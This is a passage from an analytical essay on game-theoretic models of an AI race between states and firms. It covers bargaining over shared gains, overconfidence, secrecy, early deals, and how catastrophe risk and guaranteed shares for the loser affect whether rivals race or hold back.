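Jackson and Morelli suggest that democracies rarely fight each other because their leaders are, on average, less biased. They add that the lack of bias keeps the peace, so two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war. For AI, this means a country's political system is only a rough guide to whether it would gamble.

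### Can supremacy be divided?

A state might want something that can't be shared, such as supremacy. Suppose supremacy is worth 1 to each side and anything less is worth 0. If each side has an even chance of winning, the race is worth one half to each. An equal split is worth 0 because neither side is supreme, so both prefer to race.

They could, however, toss a coin for supremacy or take turns holding it. Either arrangement would also be worth one half to each state, without the expense of racing. So when the prize can't be divided, states gain nothing from insurance but still gain from avoiding waste. The same is true of states on the square curve, which like gambles but not necessarily expensive ones.

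But as with Powell's two kings, the loser of the toss would have to submit, and a state whose turn was over would have to step down. Fearon describes the same difficulty in civil wars. A faction that agrees to share power and then seizes all of it can destroy its opponents, so they can't retaliate. He concludes that when factions can't commit to sharing state power, it can become "effectively indivisible", although nothing about power itself rules out sharing it.

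States sometimes divide things that both claim in full. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the line that China had largely imposed along their disputed border after the 1962 war. India accepted the line even though it got less than it wanted while China kept what it had. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, calls this a relative loss for India. The goodwill that followed was a separate benefit and didn't change who held the land.

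Prestige is harder to divide because only one country can be first in AI, though the country that comes second might accept leading in another field as compensation. A government that wants supremacy to be safe might settle for an arrangement in which no country is supreme, if it trusts the arrangement to last.

The border was divisible partly because neither country's share enabled it to take the rest. Two states of roughly equal strength could divide asteroids, territory or votes in the same way, but they could no longer do so if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

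## What happens when the odds are unequal, disputed or changing?

A deal is easiest to reach when the odds are even. As one side becomes more likely to win, the range of deals both sides would accept narrows slowly at first and then very quickly. The table below uses Forethought's example of a race in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and assumes both sides agree on the odds. A state with logarithmic utility and a chance p of winning would demand at least 10^(4p) units to accept a deal instead of racing.

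| Leader's chance of winning | Leader demands | Laggard demands | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 84% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 9% |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would still settle for 16% of the total, because it cares so much about the 20% chance of losing. Half the total is worth 3.70 points (the base-10 logarithm of 5,000) and racing is worth 4 points times the leader's chance of winning, so the leader prefers an equal split until that chance passes about 92%. An equal split therefore suits both sides as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

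If its chance of winning is above that, the leader wants more than half, and at 99% it wants about 91%. A deal is still possible, such as a split in proportion to the odds (9,900 units for the leader and 100 for the laggard). But at those odds the laggard would accept as little as about a tenth of what it holds today, so an agreement on the leader's best terms would be close to a surrender. The surplus from a deal shrinks sooner when states are less averse to risk. With square-root utility, it is 18% of the total when the leader's chance is 90%, and 2% at 99%.

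### When both sides expect to win

Each state bargains based on its own estimate of its odds of winning, and the two estimates may not add up to 100%. Fearon points out that if they add up to more, the range of possible deals shrinks and can disappear.

Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning the race at c. Once c is high enough that each prefers racing to receiving half the total resources, no split can satisfy both. That threshold depends on how they value resources.

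- **Logarithmic utility.** The race scores 4c and half the total scores 3.70, so the equal split survives until c passes about 92%.
- **Square-root utility.** The race scores 100c + (1 − c) and half the total scores 70.7, which puts the limit at about 70%.
- **Linear utility.** The race is worth 10,000c + (1 − c) units and half the total is worth 5,000, so the limit is about 50%, and any optimism at all is too much.

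Two states with logarithmic utility could each believe they have a 90% chance of winning, though they can't both be right, and a deal would still leave a surplus of about 2,000 units. In Fearon's example of a war over $100, two equally confident states can reach a deal only if each puts its chance of winning at 70% or less. Each expects war to yield $100 times its estimated chance of winning, minus the $20 it spends on fighting. At 70%, that is $50 each, which together takes up the full $100.

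If only one side is very confident of winning, it will reject an equal split, but both sides may still accept an unequal one. A state with logarithmic utility that puts its own chance of winning at 95% demands at least 6,310 units. Its rival will accept the remaining 3,690 unless it puts its own chance above 89%.

The 92% figure also depends on how badly the loser does. If the loser keeps 1,000 units and the winner gets 9,000, two states with logarithmic utility stop accepting an equal split once each is more than 73% confident of winning. Optimism about winning is therefore more likely to prevent an equal split when states also expect defeat to be mild.

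### Why both might be overconfident

Fearon gives three reasons why two states could both expect to win. Emotion can bias their leaders, who may come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric. Their analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, or each state can know something the other doesn't. Only the last is possible between fully rational states, since rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds.

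AI leaves room for all three. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms it runs or how good an unreleased model is. A state can even misjudge its own strength. Rendall and colleagues imagine one that enters a confrontation unaware that its rival has already broken into its computer systems.

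Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. One historian whom Fearon cites suggests that the Japanese army's secrecy may have been partly responsible. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies and knew its forces better, did not make the same mistake. Japan won the war, but its leaders had not been especially confident beforehand, so the overconfidence was mainly on Russia's side.

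Survey evidence suggests that people who advise governments are often overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, and 96% of participants would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

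An error of that size would greatly change what a state demands in Forethought's model. A logarithmic state that thinks its chance is 90% demands 3,981 units, while one that thinks it is 57% demands 191. But the study used a quiz and, by its own account, measured intuition, whereas a state could spend several months assessing a rival's AI programme with a staff of analysts. The participants also did not include Chinese officials. Professional forecasts have a mixed record. An earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them underconfident, and another found that American estimates about nuclear proliferation began overconfident and improved over time. Two minutes of training made the officials in the survey significantly less overconfident, so the bias may also be easy to reduce.

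Training can't fix a dispute that comes from secrets, because each state can gain by misleading the other. If two evenly matched states always divide the surplus equally, each gets 5,000 units. A state that convinces its rival that the odds are 90 to 10 in its own favour gets 6,989. Because a false claim could gain a state nearly 2,000 units, its rival should not believe the claim without proof. But a state that really is ahead may prefer to hide it, since revealing a breakthrough can spur the rival to work harder.

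Political scientists disagree about whether rational states could go to war because they dispute the odds of winning. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that, under certain conditions, they could not. If a rival is just as willing to fight, a state should infer that the rival knows something it doesn't, and lower its estimate of its own chances. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) replies that this argument leaves out how beliefs lead to war. One route it describes is a trade-off between risk and return, in which a state makes a tough offer that the rival will probably accept, but risks war if the rival refuses.

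An AI race can involve that trade-off. Suppose the United States believes the odds are probably even, but China may have made a secret advance that gives it a 90% chance of winning. China knows which is true. If both have logarithmic utility, the United States can offer slightly over 3,981 units, which China will accept either way, or slightly over 100, which China will accept only if it has made no advance. The low offer is worth the risk only if the United States is at least 94% sure that China has made no advance. With square-root utility, the two offers become 8,118 and 2,550, and the United States should make the low one if it is at least 43% sure. A reasonable gamble could therefore leave the United States racing a much stronger rival, even if neither side misjudged the evidence it had.

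Fear of losing therefore widens the range of possible deals and discourages each side from haggling so hard that it misses them. Better analysis would not entirely remove the risk of missing a deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that bargaining failures of this kind come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not solve them by default.

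### Would openness make a race safer?

Openness is the obvious remedy if secrecy keeps states from agreeing on the odds, but it has a drawback if no agreement follows. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a given research capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety. Devoting more to safety lowers its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it devoted to safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that affects both states. Each state prefers winning to losing, and losing to a disaster.

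The danger depends heavily on what they call the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of finishing first. (A decisive strategic advantage is different, because it describes the prize rather than the contest.) In their formula, a state whose performance exceeds its rival's by half a unit wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% when it is 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and cutting corners gains a state little, so both states are careful. The race usually gets more dangerous as decisiveness rises.

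Revealing each side's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap between them. If the states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can take more care without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, both take fewer precautions. When the two are bitter rivals and the better performer always wins, a leader ahead by 0.9 units takes every precaution, one ahead by 0.45 takes half of them, and two states that are exactly level take none. For the values plotted in the paper, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. In the same model, a race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one under secrecy.

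The historical examples come largely from the Cold War. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted the United States to think itself so far behind that it would give up the race and make concessions, but the Americans sped up their own missile building. When they learned in 1961 that they were ahead, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971 and eventually built six bombs without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far the programme had got.

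Emery-Xu, Park and Trager treat the missile race as a case of secrecy with a large gap, and the space race as one of openness with a small gap, since the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in full view and the United States followed four months later. These cases illustrate their argument but don't test it. Both races involved the same two countries in the same months, and the rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile, so it isn't obvious that one gap was large and the other small. The missile case is still a useful warning about bluffing, because a rival that believes the bluff may race harder instead of giving in.

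Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which considers states that must choose between racing and pausing. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, because a small gain from cutting corners can change who wins. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence weakens the temptation, since neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

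Forethought's surplus is largest at even odds, so evenly matched states have the most to gain from a sharing agreement. Both of these models predict that competition is also most intense at even odds, which gives such states the most reason to be reckless if they fail to make a deal. In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that openness is safer in the early stages of research and secrecy in a decisive final stage. Their model doesn't include agreements between states, so we can't use it to judge whether openness would be worth the risk as a step towards one. It does suggest that two states close to the finish should agree on terms before they compare their capabilities in detail, which is hard when they dispute the odds.

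### The argument for dealing early

Forethought argues that rivals should make a deal as soon as they can, even if one is already well ahead.

1. If both sides have the same information and reason well, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. A state that expected its chance to rise next year would already have raised its estimate.
2. Movement away from even odds shrinks the surplus by more than an equal movement towards them increases it.
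3. The average surplus therefore falls as news arrives.

If a leader has an 80% chance today, and news is equally likely to move it to 70% or 90%, the surplus is 8,409 units before the news. It becomes 9,353 units at 70% or 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685.

If the two always divide the surplus equally, the leader gains from waiting and the laggard loses. A deal today gives the leader 5,789 units. Waiting gives it either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at about 6,090, because good news strengthens its bargaining position more than bad news weakens it. The laggard gets 4,211 units today, or a gamble it values at about 3,760. It would therefore give up as much as 450 units to settle now, and the leader needs only about 300 to agree. Forethought concludes that the two should make a deal early, with the laggard compensating the leader for what it would have gained by waiting.

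However, the two states lose less by waiting than the shrinking surplus suggests. In the example, the average surplus falls by more than 700 units, but their combined loss is only about 150. A later deal still divides the full 10,000 units, and they lose only certainty about their shares. The next table shows what waiting is worth to each of two evenly matched states if they sign only after the odds have moved, with either side equally likely to become the favourite.

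| Odds when they sign | Favourite gets | Other side gets | What waiting is worth to each side today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 70–30 | 5,308 | 4,692 | 4,991 |
| 90–10 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99–1 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| 100–0 (too late for a deal) | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

If the two sides wait to make a deal until the odds reach 70–30, they lose almost nothing. If they wait until 90–10, each side loses about 8%, and if they wait until someone has won, the loss is 98%. The argument gives them a strong reason not to leave a deal until the race is nearly over, but a weak reason to hurry while the odds are moving slowly.

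The odds may not change slowly for long. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that by 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long its bombs would take. An intelligence explosion could settle a race faster than that, and governments might not recognise the last good moment to sign an agreement until it had passed.

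Each of the argument's premises can also fail. The first is that the two sides hold the same beliefs. Suppose both expect next year's news to move the odds to 90–10 but disagree about who will be the favourite. If each is more than about 60% confident that the news will favour it, both would rather wait than take an equal split now. A state with 60% confidence believes it has a 58% chance of winning the race, far below the 92% at which it would rather race than share equally. Both states therefore put the deal off, each expecting better terms, and one of them will be disappointed. Mild optimism could use up the time for a deal even though both states want one throughout.

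The second premise is that the laggard can pay the leader to settle. It holds only 10 units today, so it can't pay 300 now and must accept a smaller share of the future. That works if the two are dividing wealth, but less well if the laggard needs a minimum share to defend itself or if its leaders can't be seen to sell any of its share. States used to buy and sell territory fairly freely, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the war happened anyway. Fearon thinks the rise of nationalism made such trades harder for leaders to defend at home. A government that sold part of its country's future to a rival might face the same difficulty.

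The third premise is that the terms will bind. Two evenly matched states that agree on equal shares may find a year later that one of them has a 99% chance of winning. Under the agreement that state gets 5,000 units, but the race is now worth 9,120 to it. It would be tempted to withdraw once its chance passed 92%. A laggard that foresees this won't concede much for an early agreement, because if the leader can reopen the terms whenever its position improves, an early deal is little better for the laggard than a late one.

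### Signing before anyone understands the prize

Even a binding deal might be a mistake if the people who sign it don't understand what they are dividing. Forethought regards this as the main objection to early agreements. Signatories may later see that their reasoning was poor from the start, because they had no idea what the resources could be used for or because they have come to want different things. This is different from regretting insurance on a house that never burned down, since buying the insurance was still reasonable.

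Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

A laggard state could make the same mistake on a larger scale. With logarithmic utility and a 10% chance of winning, it would accept anything above 3 units. If it later concluded that every unit was equally valuable, its chance would turn out to have been worth about 1,000. The leader risks less, since it would give up its large claim only for a large share. The objection therefore applies most to lopsided deals. An equal split keeps either side from giving up its prospects for almost nothing, though it can still turn out badly, for example if the treaty divides asteroids and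 the important resource turns out to be something else.

Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly with individuals in mind. One is to allow a deal only between parties who can show that they understand it, but nobody could bar the United States or China for failing such a test. Another is to let a future AI cancel a deal that it judges to have been badly conceived. Between states that could be dangerous, because the side about to win would have a strong incentive to argue that the deal had been a mistake.

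Capping how much anyone can commit looks more useful for states. Forethought tentatively suggests a limit of 10% of a person's eventual claim. Suppose two evenly matched states guaranteed the loser a tenth of the total and raced for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, they would get 87% of the benefit of an equal split. The winner would give up only 1,000 of 10,000 units, so it would have less to regret if the states had misjudged what they were dividing. They could sign the guarantee early and keep negotiating over the rest while neither was close to winning.

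## Does the risk of a shared catastrophe make states hold back?

In Forethought's model, a race hurts only the loser. But a real AI race could end badly for everyone, for instance if the winner took so few precautions that it lost control of its AI. This shared danger gives both sides a reason to slow down, and researchers have built several models to find out when that reason is strong enough.

Most of these models compare racing with restraint and don't include an agreement to divide the gains. Sharing enters them indirectly. How hard states race depends on the gap between winning and losing, and a sharing agreement narrows that gap because the loser gets more and the winner gets less. (This assumes that the winner pays what it promised, which is a separate problem.)

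The usual starting point is the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up precautions to gain speed. "Enmity" measures how much worse it is for a team to see a rival win than to win itself. When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the share of possible precautions that the leader takes equals its lead divided by the enmity. For example, if abandoning every precaution moves a team ahead by 1 unit, a leader with a 0.4-unit lead takes 40% of precautions when enmity is 1 and 80% when it is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to lower enmity, such as sharing technology or merging into joint projects.

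### When racing pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two states that each decide once, at the same moment, whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting precautions. One of them will then be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each state's expected outcome depends on four numbers.

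- The state that builds AGI first receives A.
- The other state receives B, from adopting the technology later.
- If either state accelerates, both bear a cost c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.
- If only one accelerates, the slower state still has a chance x of being first. If both choose the same pace, the odds are even.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 10 (B), a state that falls behind still has a 30% chance of coming first (x), and the danger created by accelerating lowers each state's payoff by 10 (c). If both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 55. If only one accelerates, it has a 70% chance of coming first and expects 73, or 63 after subtracting 10 for the danger. The other state expects 27. If both accelerate, their chances are even again but the danger still lowers each payoff by 10,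 so each expects 45.

Racing is therefore the better choice whether the rival holds back (63 against 55) or races (45 against 27). So both states race and each ends up with 45, when each could have had 55 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950.

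A state that races alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the gain from racing is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Racing dominates if this gain exceeds the cost of racing, c. In the example, the gain is 0.2 × 90 = 18 and the cost is 10.

If the two states agree that the winner will transfer 30 to the loser, winning is worth 70 and losing 40. The gain from racing then falls to 0.2 × 30, or 6, which is less than the cost of 10.

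| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff without a transfer | Payoff with a transfer of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 55 | 55 |
| Race | Hold back | 63 | 51 |
| Hold back | Race | 27 | 39 |
| Race | Race | 45 | 45 |

With the transfer, a state does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. The result is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the two states agree on which they prefer.

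The transfer leaves the average prize at 55, so states with linear utility gain nothing from it as insurance, as in Forethought's race. But it makes restraint possible, which is worth 10 to each. A shared danger therefore gives even these states a reason to share, as long as sharing changes how they behave.

Any transfer above 20 would make restraint stable in this example. If a state that raced alone were certain to win, the transfer would have to exceed 35. So states have to share more when the outcome depends more on speed.

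In RAND's model, making the catastrophe worse can't rule out a mutual race. Once one state races, both suffer the full harm, c, whatever the other does, so c doesn't affect whether the other should race too. Even if c were 1,000, a state whose rival was racing would still gain 18 by joining in. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models competition between the United States and China and finds that a more harmful catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which a rational state deploys AI even though doing so is harmful overall. Smaller disasters don't deter the states either, because the winner still takes everything, but sharing the prize weakens the motive to be first.

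In the RAND example, only an equal split removes the incentive to race against a state that is already racing. Abraham and colleagues note that c might in reality be higher if both states accelerated. With an equal split, even a slightly higher c when both accelerate would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

### How much trust does restraint need?

In the coordination game, a state has to guess what its rival will do. Holding back gains 4 if the rival also holds back (55 instead of 51), but loses 6 if the rival races (39 instead of 45). With the transfer of 30, a state should hold back only if it is at least 60% confident that its rival will do the same.

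The confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back equals the gain from racing divided by the loss from the danger. A transfer of 21 is enough to make restraint stable, but each state would have to be 96% sure that the other would hold back. A transfer of 40 lowers this to 20%. Sharing more than the minimum makes restraint less fragile, which could matter a lot between states that distrust each other as much as the United States and China do.

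Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this kind of trust was out of reach. He thought any arms control would be extremely unstable, because states could break out of a treaty too easily and one that fell months behind might never catch up. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes him and replies that if the danger is great enough, neither side has an incentive to cheat once it is sure the other will comply, though it accepts that becoming sure is the hard part.

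Heads of AI companies have described much the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology.

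In one version of the model, each firm would stop at once if its rival did, but suspects that the rival might be irrational and never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they might stop immediately or race to disaster, and either outcome is stable. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help. When a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection removes this problem, because a rival can respond almost at once.

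### When the states can respond to each other

States choose their pace repeatedly, as in a second version of RAND's model, where they choose in every round until AGI arrives. AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round. If both states knew which round would be the last, they would race in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Because they don't know, the threat of retaliation can keep both from racing. Under a "grim trigger", for example, both hold back until either one races, and then both race in every round after that.

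In the example without a transfer, suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and that AI earns the same in the meantime at either pace. A state that breaks the agreement gets a one-round head start, which is worth 18 if AGI arrives during that round, or 1.8 on average. But it also sets off a race that leaves it 10 worse off. It should therefore hold back, even though racing would be its dominant strategy if it chose only once.

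The threat works only if the rival can respond in time. A round is in effect the time a state takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to match its pace. If AGI has more than a 56% chance of arriving within that time, the head start is worth more than 10 and restraint is no longer stable. An intelligence explosion or good secrecy could make the chance that high. With a transfer of 30, the head start is worth at most 6, so restraint is stable however slow the response.

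Earnings before AGI arrives can also lead states to race. Suppose each state earns 10 a round from AI when both hold back, 11 when both race, and 12 when it races alone. AGI takes nine rounds to arrive on average, so racing earns 9 more before then. That nearly cancels the danger of 10, and the head start makes up the difference. A transfer of 30 would not restore restraint here, because it applies only to the final prize, not to profits made during the race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easiest when restraint earns at least as much as racing until AGI arrives. That condition may not hold for AI, since companies with better models usually attract more customers.

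### How bad does the catastrophe have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers the simplest model. Two states each choose whether to build superintelligence, and nothing happens if neither does. A state that builds it alone either wins the race or loses control of the superintelligence, which dooms both states. If its rival is holding back, a state should hold back too when the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The threshold reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

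How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side can lose if neither races. But sharing the gains lowers the threshold by making victory worth less. A state that would have to give away 30% of its gains if it won would be deterred by a 7% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%.

Roussel and colleagues assume that someone may build superintelligence even if both states are careful. In their model, a state that pauses takes no risk but can still win, so pausing means something like developing slowly with every precaution. They score a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 1 − W and a loss of control as −C. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (winning and losing are equally good) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The other two variables are the gap in capability between the states and their uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

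Roussel and colleagues give a state that races and wins a 15% chance of losing control. They base this figure on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Those answers are about the arrival of superintelligence in general, so they are only a rough guide to how much risk racing would add.

The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds.

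- **Preemption.** Only a mutual race is stable.
- **Trust.** A mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in the coordination game above.
- **Safe Harmony.** Only a mutual pause is stable.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper plots. Racing against a rival that has paused then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable when C exceeds about 1.6, meaning that going from losing the race to losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as going from winning to losing. A race remains stable until C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, both a pause and a race are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

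A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, a pause becomes stable at about 0.8 and a race stops being stable at about 5.9. Roussel and colleagues raise the loser's payoff without reducing the winner's, whereas a transfer would also reduce the winner's. If the winner handed over 15% of the prize, the gap would narrow by the same amount, but the threshold for a stable pause would fall only to just under 1.0. The transfer is a little less effective because it leaves the winner with less to lose in a catastrophe.

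The laggard is harder to restrain than the leader. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states race or both pause. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38%. It will race unless C exceeds about 3.6, whereas the leader will pause whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.4. If W is 0.7, the laggard will pause once C exceeds about 2.2. A guaranteed share therefore matters most for the laggard, which would otherwise race to catch up.

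*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which restraint is a matter of speed. Two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed between the two. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Firms that hold back develop AI no faster than safety research advances, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A firm's profits rise at a rate α as its own AI improves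 and fall at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each adds 0.5 to its speed, and their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If only one firm slows down, it gives up 0.5 × 2, or 1, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two figures divide the possible levels of danger into three regions. (The danger here is a rate of disaster per unit of time, averaged over a race that never stops.)

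1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Permanent pacing is not stable, because the extra profits outweigh the danger.
2. Between 0.5 and 1, both would do better by pacing, but a race is also stable.
3. Above 1, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to keep AI development in step with safety, partly because they give up less growth by doing so. Patience also helps if the danger rises as AI gets further ahead of safety. In that case, even very fast safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, because a race can still be stable when the danger is low.

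The model has no prize and no transfers, but it can be adapted to include some sharing. Suppose an agreement passed on part of each firm's gains to its rival, so that α fell to 1.5 and β to 0.5. Both firms would gain as much as before from racing together, so the lower boundary would stay at 0.5, but the upper boundary would fall from 1 to 0.75. Sharing would shrink the region in which firms race only because they expect each other to, but they would still race when the danger is low enough for both to profit.

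Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new models until they deploy them. During this delay, a firm that races in secret gains a lead before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead if both race afterwards. Whatever the length of the delay, pacing fails in the first region and is stable in the third. In the middle region, it is stable only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay at which pacing is stable is about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal models, so that rivals can learn of progress before deployment.

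The players in this model are firms that care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government would presumably care about its citizens' lives as well as its revenue, so a disaster would be worse for it and restraint easier. But a military programme could stay secret until it was finished, whereas a firm eventually has to release a model to make money from it.

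### How much of the race comes from the prize?

A state or company might go too fast because it wants the prize, or because others bear part of the danger it creates. Sharing the gains would directly affect only the first reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two in a model of three AI companies. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%.

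Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap in risk if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%. These figures assume the contest is removed first. Averaged over both orders, removing it closes 65% of the gap in the higher-risk case and 44% in the other. The inputs are also hypothetical rather than estimated, and Gan chose how strongly the companies respond to the contest so that they would race at the assumed speed. Still, the prize accounts for a large part of the danger in both cases, so an agreement to share it could make a race much safer without limiting anyone's speed.

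A small guaranteed share could also backfire. In a companion model of two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at a further 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After development costs, each country's expected payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one advances in secret and meets no response, it gets 3.2 and the country that waits gets 0.6. Monitoring can deter cheating because a country that catches its rival in time would restart its own programme, to get 1.0 instead of 0.6. A guaranteed share that raised the waiting country's payoff above 1.0 would remove its incentive to restart, and so weaken the deterrent.

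Suppose the cheater had to leave the other country 15% of the control it won. Cheating would still be better for the cheater than not cheating (2.7 against 2.5), but the country that waited would now get about 1.1. It would rather accept its 15% than restart a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would no longer be believable. A guarantee of 25% would solve the problem, because the cheater would then get only 2.4, less than the 2.5 it would get by not cheating. This depends on the victim trusting a rival that has just broken one promise to keep another. Without that trust, the victim would restart the race.

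### What the models agree on, and what they leave out

In all the models that vary both the danger and the prize, less danger is needed to make restraint stable when the prize is smaller. All these models also have a range of danger levels at which racing and restraint are both stable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share many assumptions and the later ones build on the earlier ones.

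The models differ on whether danger alone can end a race. In RAND's model it can't, because one racing state is enough to cause all the harm. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a state that holds back alone makes disaster less likely, so it will hold back if the danger is great enough. Which assumption is more realistic depends on where the risk comes from. A leading state that slows down makes an accident in its own laboratories less likely, but it can't prevent one in its rival's.

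None of these models covers risk aversion over resources, which was the whole basis of Forethought's argument. The table combines the two arguments, using Forethought's race for 10,000 units and RAND's assumption that a state racing alone has a 70% chance of winning. It assumes that a catastrophe leaves both states with 1 unit, as if both had lost. The table shows how much risk of catastrophe racing would have to add before a state stopped wanting to race against a rival that was holding back.

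| Share guaranteed to the loser | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| 1% | 12% | 28% |
| 10% | 5% | 24% |
| 30% | 2% | 14% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Without a guarantee, both kinds of state are equally ready to race. A guarantee of 10% barely changes the choice of a state with linear utility, but it gives a cautious state most of what it wants, so the cautious state stops wanting to race once the risk of catastrophe reaches 5%. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be much worse than being left with 1 unit, so both kinds of state would in reality stop wanting to race at a lower risk.

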